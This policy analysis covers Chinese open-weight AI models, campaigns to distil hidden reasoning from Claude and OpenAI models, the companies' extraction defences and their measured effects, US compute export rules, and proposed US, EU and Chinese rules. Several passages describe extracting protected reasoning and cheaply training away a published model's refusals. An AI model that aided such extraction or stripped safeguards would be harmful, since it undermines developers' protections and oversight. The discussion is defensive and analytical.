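Lambert estimated that it would take more than six months to build replacements for Chinese open-weight models and get them widely adopted. DoorDash's figures cover only the time users need to switch, and they suggest that switching is quick for most uses but takes months for a few. A company with a deeply embedded model could wait six months for an American replacement and then spend up to six more installing it.

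The first part has already taken longer than Lambert's minimum. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for leading American open models in July 2025. Sixteen months later, the committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. The best American model placed tenth in the independent ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese models. Uren agrees that the open models from Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines are "just not as good".

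A determined effort might not take as long as that record suggests. American companies could keep using Chinese models throughout those sixteen months, so they had little reason to pay for a domestic alternative, and a ban would give them a reason. American laboratories also know how to train better models. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's combined index of benchmarks, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A company with a closed model well ahead of Kimi could in principle publish a weaker model within weeks. But the company would be giving customers a free alternative to its own products, and a model that was good at hacking would raise the same safety questions as GLM-5.3.

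If Chinese AI development slowed, an American developer would have more time to match Chinese models and would find it easier, though its customers would be waiting for a less impressive model. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Z.AI postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and suggests that Chinese models could fall as far as nine months behind the American frontier.

Lambert's estimate therefore seems reasonable for the most demanding users and too pessimistic for much of the routine work that DoorDash described. He works on American open models, so he knows what building one involves, but he might also benefit if the government paid for more of them. His worry about researchers holds even for a shorter wait, because a doctoral student may not be able to pause a project midway.

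### The comparison with Huawei

The committees argue that waiting is risky too. In 2012, another House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear the same will happen with AI models, which they think will be even harder to trace because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Composer 2 was built on Kimi without disclosure, which supports the point about tracing.

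The comparison works less well for the cost of removal, because replacing a model requires no physical work on towers. DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, which a telephone company would be unlikely to manage with Huawei radios. Replacement is expensive when a company has adapted a model or embedded it in a product. The company can reduce that expense by recording which model each product uses and keeping its training data and tests ready for another. It has good commercial reasons to do this whether or not Congress acts.

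The chairmen also worry that Chinese developers will attract users with free models and then change the terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Airbnb and DoorDash would still have the copies they already hold, so they depend on Chinese developers mainly for future versions. If China stopped publishing those, American users would have much the same options as under an American ban. They could keep using an ageing copy, pay more for a hosted model, or switch to whatever open-weight models American companies had built by then.

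## Blocking distillation at the source, September to December 2026

A Chinese developer's next open-weight model depends partly on training with the outputs of American hosted models and partly on access to American chips. American companies and officials can restrict both, which could delay or weaken the model. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported large gains against distillation, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

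### How much distillation contributes

Blocking distillation will achieve little if models gain little from it. In July Sokhansanj argued that nobody knew enough about its contribution to justify strong measures. He pointed to DeepSeek, which accounted for about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted in February yet makes some of China's most powerful models. Distillation might improve models near the frontier, or it might mostly help smaller ones. He suggested that CAISI study the question, including whether existing open-weight models would provide the same benefit.

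The DeepSeek comparison is weak evidence. Anthropic counted only the traffic it found on its own service, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of collecting outputs from its models too. A well-chosen set of 150,000 exchanges might teach a model more than millions of routine ones. Lambert's technical judgement that Fable 5 probably contributed nothing to Kimi K3 doesn't cover what older Claude models may have contributed.

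*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the threat as more serious and links it to China's growing shortage of computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the computing power available to train it.

OpenAI came closer to measuring the contribution in an internal study, which its *Combatting adversarial distillation* described on 20 November. The researchers wanted to know how much additional hacking ability a teacher model's exact reasoning traces would transfer to a student model when the teacher worked on coding and defensive security tasks. They started every run from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what a customer normally sees, which was the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The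 other was given the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

After the initial fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better. After the researchers gave both students some reinforcement learning, that student led only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better at smaller budgets, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. The budget is the computing power a student may use while working on a problem, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

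OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of hacking ability. That is a fair reading if the main worry is a well-funded attacker who can afford the largest budget. But the result also suggests that a developer can train a student that is about as good for many purposes without ever seeing a hidden trace. The baseline was a distilled model, so the comparison doesn't show how much a student gains from distillation overall. OpenAI also sells the models it is trying to protect, and no outside group is known to have repeated the study.

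### The September disclosures

Sokhansanj had written in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining complete hidden reasoning. He thought such evidence would matter legally because a company keeps its model's full reasoning secret, while it can hardly claim that answers available to any customer are trade secrets.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported on 30 September that a group had been trying to extract protected reasoning since the first week of July. The group had not broken OpenAI's encryption or reached stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA.

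Anthropic had published a broader account that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reports further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. According to Reuters in The Business Times, the company linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, about 12 times the February total. It named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI among the developers responsible.

One distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so the target was presumably Fable 5. This makes it somewhat more plausible that Moonshot distilled Fable, as Kratsios claimed, but the case could have involved another laboratory or happened after K3 was finished.

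Anthropic also accused Z.AI of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. If the accusation is correct, it is the most direct public link so far between distillation and a dangerous open-weight model. However, Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and proof of an attempt would not show how much GLM-5.3 gained from it.

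### What the defences achieved

On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before. It had restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, built filters to recognise extraction attempts, and penalised persistent abuse with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests (The Tribune, *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*). The company said it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. If that estimate is right, it gave up substantial revenue.

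OpenAI's figures come from tests rather than real traffic. Six attacking models tried to recover hidden reasoning and adapted to the defences. OpenAI compared the results for GPT-6 Astra, which had its original safeguards, with those for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on 17 November with new ones.

| Reported change | What the company counted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: down 90% to 99% | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude |
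| OpenAI: 54.0% to 0.2% | Average success in recovering reasoning from an earlier request |
| OpenAI: 22.9% to 0.9% | Average success in recovering reasoning from the current request |

Both companies measured their own products. Anthropic's figure describes actual campaigns, but the company can count only extraction it detects. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no independent auditor has confirmed the fall, and that distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

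OpenAI's headline figure, a 270-fold fall in average success rate from 54.0% to 0.2%, slightly overstates the improvement. An attacker who finds reasoning from either kind of request equally useful will pick the easier target. The higher of the two average success rates was 54.0% before the changes and 0.9% afterwards, a 60-fold fall, which is still a large gain. However, one of the six attackers could do much better than the average, and the test doesn't cover distillers who need only the visible answers.

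### Sixteen million exchanges, cut by 90% and 99%

Anthropic's percentages are easier to judge when applied to the campaigns it disclosed in February.

| Laboratory | Exchanges in February's disclosure | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 340,000 | 34,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| All three, rounded | 16 million | 1.6 million | 160,000 |

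The exchanges left after a 90% cut could still be very useful. DeepSeek fine-tuned its smaller R1 models on about 800,000 worked solutions, half the number of the 1.6 million remaining exchanges. MiniMax alone would have more than enough to repeat that fine-tuning, provided most of its exchanges were of good quality.

A 99% cut would hurt much more, leaving the three laboratories with 160,000 exchanges in total, fewer than the 283,000 traces per teacher that Griot and colleagues collected for *Compress-Distill*. That might be enough to improve a narrow skill, such as using one kind of tool, but it would be little data for copying a general model's range of abilities. The cut would also make it harder to use the teacher as a judge, because the teacher has to respond to each new attempt by the student.

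These calculations treat Anthropic's figure as a cut in exchanges, but it is a cut in reasoning tokens. A distiller might lose 99% of the reasoning and still keep many of the visible answers, which OpenAI's study suggests are good training material. The number of exchanges before any cut has also risen since February. A 90% cut from nearly 200 million would leave almost 20 million, more than the three laboratories' combined traffic in the February disclosure.

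Distillers can also use resold transcripts, which a host can't easily cut off. Anthropic says some laboratories buy them from resellers, who often save their customers' conversations without consent. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as the harder problem, because many of those conversations came from legitimate users. Purchased transcripts are less flexible than direct access, though, since the buyer can't choose the questions.

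### The incentive to keep trying

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), published in early September, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation more expensive or the resulting models worse. It concludes that governments might need broader policy tools. The paper predates Anthropic's and OpenAI's published results, so its argument is worth re-examining against those numbers.

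It holds up fairly well. A laboratory will keep distilling as long as the next batch of data costs less than producing equally good data itself. Making Claude's reasoning 100 times harder to get might make distilling Claude no longer worthwhile, but the laboratory can switch to another model. Moonshot appears to have done so. A person familiar with its work told Reuters that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became more difficult to use. Defences therefore need to cover most of the strong hosted models, or laboratories will be able to distil from whichever is least protected. OpenAI says that it shares warning signs of distillation with other providers, which should help.

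Blocking can also support the fraud cases Fedasiuk recommended. Sokhansanj thinks a distiller who returns under a false identity after the host cuts off access might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A company that detects and bans distillers therefore creates the kind of record a prosecutor would need. However, a prosecution would have little effect on a laboratory whose staff and assets stay in China.

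### The rule on overseas computing

On 19 November the Commerce Department began to require licences for supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies through data centres outside the United States. The rule also covers companies headquartered in other restricted countries. The House had tried to close the same gap in January with the Remote Access Security Act.

The licence requirement applies to arrangements above roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, then:

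750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that speed, DeepSeek V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would take around four months to train. A model at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The limit allows developers to fine-tune models and train fairly small ones, but not to train a new flagship model in a reasonable time.

Operators already providing these services have 90 days to obtain a licence. Under guidance issued on 1 December, the deadline is 17 February 2027 and requests will be reviewed case by case. The department also began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four South-east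 Asian countries.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that both companies faced delays. Its unnamed sources gave different causes for different parts of the delay.

| Reported effect | Cause given | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missing its planned November release | Partly the defences against distillation | Already behind schedule |
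| GLM-5.5 slipping into early 2027 or later | The computing rule | Forecast |
| Slower development at Moonshot | Defences against distillation | Already happening, by an unstated amount |
| Moonshot's major releases 12 months apart or more, up from six | Complete loss of overseas computing | Forecast |

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The rule took effect only on the 19th and gave existing operators time to obtain licences, so it can hardly explain why the model was already late. Stronger defences are a better explanation, though one source called them only part of the cause. A model of about 3 trillion parameters can also run late for many ordinary reasons.

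Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, drew a similar distinction in comments to VOA. He expects the defences to affect post-training first, because that is when a developer refines an existing model with data from another. This should slow updates soon. The computing rule matters more for pretraining, the much larger run that gives a new flagship its basic abilities, so it should slow the next generation of models.

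The two measures probably reinforce each other. A shortage of chips pushes a laboratory towards distillation, as Lambert pointed out, but a laboratory that can't distil has to use more of its own computing power. It is impossible to tell from the reports how much later Kimi K4 would arrive under only one of the measures.

If losing Claude's outputs really slowed Moonshot, that is indirect evidence that distillation had been helping, although the company insists that K3's gains came from its own architecture. But the evidence for the slowdown is one anonymous account, and American restrictions are also a convenient explanation for a missed deadline.

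Moonshot seems more exposed to the rule than Z.AI. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Reuters' source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. Moonshot was looking for computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, so a complete loss of overseas access is the worst case.

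### What lawful API users pay

The defences also burden legitimate customers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products, and Anthropic's new restrictions are an example of this trade-off.

When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so Claude can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the rest of the conversation is unchanged. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August on four other models.

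Many developers change earlier parts of a conversation for good reasons. For example, a company's support assistant may shorten old messages so that a long case still fits in the model's memory. If the software sends back Claude's reasoning with the shortened conversation, the API returns an error. The developer can have the API discard the reasoning instead, but Claude then continues without it and may use many more tokens. Anthropic offers its own tools for shortening conversations, and people who use its finished products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything. The main burden of the restrictions is therefore extra engineering work, which falls on developers who have done nothing wrong.

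Mistaken blocks affect legitimate users more directly. Anthropic says its filters wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applied to each request, a research group that sent 200,000 prompts could have up to 200 of them blocked. Since 24 September the company has also charged for some blocked requests, even when the model produced no answer. The expense would usually be small, but researchers whose ordinary work resembles extraction could be blocked more often than average.

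A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, raises a related objection to Anthropic's limits on help with developing frontier models. Because the line between that work and safety research is blurred, the post predicts that the filters will block more than Anthropic intends. Its main complaint is that Anthropic limits Fable's ability without telling the user. When Anthropic suspects distillation, it instead switches to an Opus model and tells the user, so a researcher at least knows that the results come from a different model.

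Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to supervise AI agents. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. He concedes that a model's written reasoning is not always reliable, but it often shows the first sign of trouble. OpenAI already hid the exact traces and showed summaries instead, so the November changes closed off access that customers were never supposed to have, though some developers may have found it useful.

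An open-weight model avoids this problem because its user can read every token it produces. Stricter hosts therefore give developers who need detailed records another reason to choose open-weight models, including the Chinese ones whose progress the defences are meant to slow.

### Later and fewer open releases

For open-weight users, the drawback of these measures is that future models would arrive later or be less capable. But a delay could also improve security by giving defenders a longer head start. If Moonshot takes 12 months instead of six to produce its next major model, K4 would follow K3 in July 2027 rather than January 2027. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in those extra six months.

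Moonshot is only one supplier, however, and another, Z.AI, released GLM-5.4 in late November. Z.AI built it on an existing base of 750 billion parameters and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that claim is even partly right, better engineering can make up for some of the lost computing power. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks a shift to domestic chips could later leave China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

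The delay would also affect lawful users. Businesses that want to run a capable model privately would wait longer for an upgrade, as would American developers who use Chinese open-weight models as teachers. Blocking unauthorized distillation doesn't give those developers a lawful alternative. A company that hosts its own models could offer one by licensing their outputs to vetted open-weight developers, but that would help those developers build free competitors, so the company is unlikely to do it on a large scale unless it is paid or pressured to.

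## Rules that reach open weights, June to December 2026

Defences against distillation and limits on chips can delay the next open-weight model, but they place no duties on anyone who publishes or uses one. In the second half of 2026, officials and lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Beijing worked on rules that would impose such duties. The EU's rules were already law, while most of the American ones were bills in committee that will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

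### A review that developers can decline

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and it leaves the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

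The order adds that nothing in these provisions authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. The word "publication" should give open-weight developers some reassurance, but the sentence limits only that section of the order, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used existing powers to send Anthropic its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

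Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but points out that it sets up many procedures, including the classified tests and the review window. A later government that wanted compulsory reviews would already have most of the procedures it needed.

The timetable suits companies that host their models. It counts back 30 days from when a developer shares a model with selected partners, but a developer who uploads weights for everyone at once skips that step. The tests also cover only hacking, so they would miss a model whose main danger was its knowledge of biology. The framework the White House published in August did not cover open models.

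### When strangers modify a reviewed model

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained on the day of the order that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the review compulsory.

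As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check the model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

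That last provision protects developers from a review that never ends. The duty to follow the NSA's recommendations is more worrying for open weights. A developer could follow a recommendation to filter more training data or wait a month. But a developer who published weights could not monitor users for signs of an attack, as a host could, so a recommendation to do so would in effect forbid publication.

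The bill also requires a review before deployment "following substantial modifications". This is straightforward for a hosted model, since only the host can change it or permit changes. But suppose an American company publishes a model's weights in March after a clean review. In April a hobbyist trains away the refusals at little cost, and in May a security firm trains the altered copy on hacking exercises and uploads the result. The bill's effect would depend on who has to return to the NSA for another review.

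| Who must seek the new review | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The company that published the model | It answers for changes it can't see or prevent, so it can't safely publish |
| Whoever made the change | The security firm might comply; people abroad or behind a pseudonym could ignore the duty |
| The company, but only for its own new versions | Publishing remains possible, and altered copies go unreviewed |

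According to MeriTalk, the duty falls on developers, which is consistent with all three readings. Only the last is fully compatible with publishing weights. It would also be reasonably safe if the original review had already accounted for how others were likely to modify the model. The NSA could do this by testing a version with the refusals removed and with further training in hacking, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The NSA would then have already seen anything the hobbyist's change in April could add.

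A size threshold could cover the rare outsider who alters a model using a great deal of computing power. SB 1047, the California bill, set its threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. But a threshold can't replace testing altered versions, because most people can make cheap changes that fall below it.

Gottheimer would prefer the government to do this work itself. He argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace an official review. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

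### Powers to stop a release

Several other American proposals would let officials stop a model, and they fit open weights to different degrees. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three of them:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or its deployment, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
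- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers and other covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut their AI systems down.
- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a government-led process for testing models and prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could hold back weights that a developer had not yet published, but it could do nothing about copies that others already held. The shutdown duty raises the same problem as early versions of SB 1047, in which a similar duty had to be limited to copies the developer controlled. Unless the new bill has the same limit, no publisher of weights could comply.

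Warner's prohibition is unusual because it would apply to people who alter models. It might discourage the casual sharing of tools that strip refusals. But researchers use the same tools to test how well safeguards survive, and a security team may need them when a model refuses to examine malicious code. Both groups would need an exemption.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in court. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Also in September, Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

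The November elections improved the prospects of this kind of law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that Representative Lori Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without her Republican co-author. A Republican president can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. In the final weeks of the old Congress, negotiators were mainly trying to add chip controls and the BLADE Act's measures against distillation to the defence bill.

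### Open-source models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It applies to any developer who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and under its preamble, offering a model for direct download counts as doing so. Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from some of these duties, and Article 55 adds others for developers of models that pose "systemic risk".

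| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
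| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model doesn't qualify if some commercial users need a separate licence. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because large companies that sell access to models need an agreement with Moonshot. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore have all the duties that the developer of a closed model has.

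The exemption makes sense for ordinary models because most of the duties it waives are about documentation, and someone who has the weights and a description of the architecture can find out much of what the documents would contain. It does not cover models with systemic risk, because that risk comes from what a model can do and how many people it could affect, and publishing the weights reduces neither.

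The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold. DeepSeek V3 is below it, so R1, which was built on V3, would probably have escaped the presumption despite the alarm it caused.

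A developer who publishes weights has to reduce nearly all the risk before release, by filtering the training data, testing what further training could bring out, and starting with hosted access if the results are unclear. After release, it can publish a safer version, warn users, ask platforms to remove harmful copies, and report the incidents it hears about. The Act's preamble urges developers who plan an open-source release to contact regulators early, because compliance may be harder after release.

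Developers can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. They also need not protect a model that is less capable than one the public can already download, much as the AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published one.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for the new version only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁴, or twice what DeepSeek V3 took to train. This threshold keeps hobbyists outside the Act, but someone could make a published model much more dangerous with far less computing power. As with the American bill, the original developer has to anticipate such changes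 in its own tests.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require developers to reduce risks, and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers who released their models before August 2025, including Meta with Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. A recall works on a hosted model, but for published weights it would amount to closing the official download page, so the threat of a fine before release is likely to matter more.

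### Keeping Chinese models out of government

Governments can also restrict models through what they buy. Gottheimer's second bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a broader ban on all Chinese-developed AI models in federal agencies. Gottheimer introduced the bill on 1 October with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, and it went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee.

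The word "relies" is hard to interpret. A customer-service program that sends its questions to Qwen clearly relies on a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2 probably does too, since it began as Kimi K2.5. Nvidia's Nemotron models were trained largely on the outputs of Chinese models but contain none of their weights. If "relies" covered Nemotron, the government would also lose some of the best American open models. Backdoors are the main reason for the ban, so the wording should at least cover products that contain Chinese weights. A model trained on another model's outputs might in principle acquire unwanted behavior from it, but agencies could test for that without excluding every such model.

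The ban would also need an exception for research, because CAISI tests Chinese models for the government and can hardly do so without running them on government computers. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, would have let agencies use such models with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, MeriTalk reported. The bill would also have created a regularly updated list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A list would help small suppliers who don't know where a model came from, though it could never be complete, because Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives.

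In their November report, the two Republican committee chairmen recommended going further. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several of their 12 proposals. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work as well as government systems, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

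The proposal on infrastructure would affect private users, such as a hospital that runs a Chinese model to protect its network. Trump's June order offers a possible substitute, since it directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". If the hospital got that access before the ban took effect, it might be better protected, but it could not use a hosted model on records that must stay on the premises.

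Federal contracts could also indirectly affect the private market. A software company that sells to agencies and to the public may drop the Chinese model from its product altogether to avoid maintaining two versions.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, according to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of the largest language models.

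Accounts of the thresholds differ. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reads the draft as covering a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, usage or training efficiency.

According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the draft covers a model only if it was trained on "important data" and either has 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the top ten. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. If training on such data is an additional condition, the draft covers fewer models than ChinaTalk suggests.

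The parameter threshold would matter more at first than the computing threshold. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by late October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. But developers can choose a model's size, so they could stay just below the parameter threshold. The top-ten condition is harder to plan for, because ranking bodies disagree and a model could qualify by being unusually safe or efficient.

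None of these conditions measures danger directly, although the commerce ministry cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure as one of its reasons. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in its ability to build cyberattacks but has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, so the draft would cover a model like it only through the rankings.

China's draft excludes open-source technology that is already public, so K3's weights would remain free to use. American export law stops applying to weights once someone publishes them, but the Chinese draft may treat the first upload of a new model as an export. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5, at about 3 trillion parameters, could be an early test. The ministry promises simpler procedures for exports that involve open-source AI, such as automatic licences, which suggests that it doesn't intend to stop open releases. But if publication requires a licence, officials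 could later make the licence harder to get. ChinaTalk points out that the draft gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final version takes effect.

A registration requirement took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list takes effect. Companies must register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad or transfer control of one to a foreign owner, even if the deal is already under way. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. The agreements that Moonshot requires from large American hosts look like licensing technology abroad, so Moonshot might have to register new agreements if they cover technology that isn't already public.

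Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, website or online service without an export licence. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export from China, although a Chinese company that owned the servers might get an automatic licence. This is nearly the reverse of the American position in June, when Lutnick restricted foreigners' use of two hosted models but export law did not restrict published weights.

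The ministries planned to take comments for a month before deciding on a final version. If they applied the open-source procedures generously, American users would notice little change. If they didn't, Beijing could cut off future Chinese open-weight models more effectively than Washington can, because it has power over the developers before they publish.

### Help for American open models

Support for American open-weight models grew partly from fear of depending on Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress on 15 September that more American open-source AI was key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

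Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) on 27 August. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to using American open models, work with companies and startups to remove them, and publish comparisons with leading models from foreign adversaries. The comparisons would cover cost, performance, use and security risks (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) still lists it at the committee stage.

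Published comparisons would help companies, which now choose between models largely from developers' own claims and public benchmarks. A government test could show that an American model is good enough for a job they now use Qwen for. China's state-run Global Times, in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, accuses the bill of double standards because it promotes American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The complaint has some merit, since buyers would learn more if the department applied the same security tests to both.

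Judging by Evans's summary, the bill's main weakness is that it provides no money, computing power or training data. American open models trail Chinese ones on price and performance, and better advice to buyers won't change that.

The November congressional report addresses this gap. As Uren quotes it, the report recommends a national initiative to give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, and "lawful access to American frontier models for training". Federal purchases would guarantee some demand. It also suggests a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

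Lawful access to teacher models is the boldest of these ideas, because American hosts' terms generally forbid it. Uren jokes that it will horrify lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic. Permission is a bigger obstacle than price. At Fable's July price of $50 per million output tokens, 800,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost a developer $400,000, very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. The government could pay hosts for licences, or make licences a condition of federal contracts.

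### Five instruments compared

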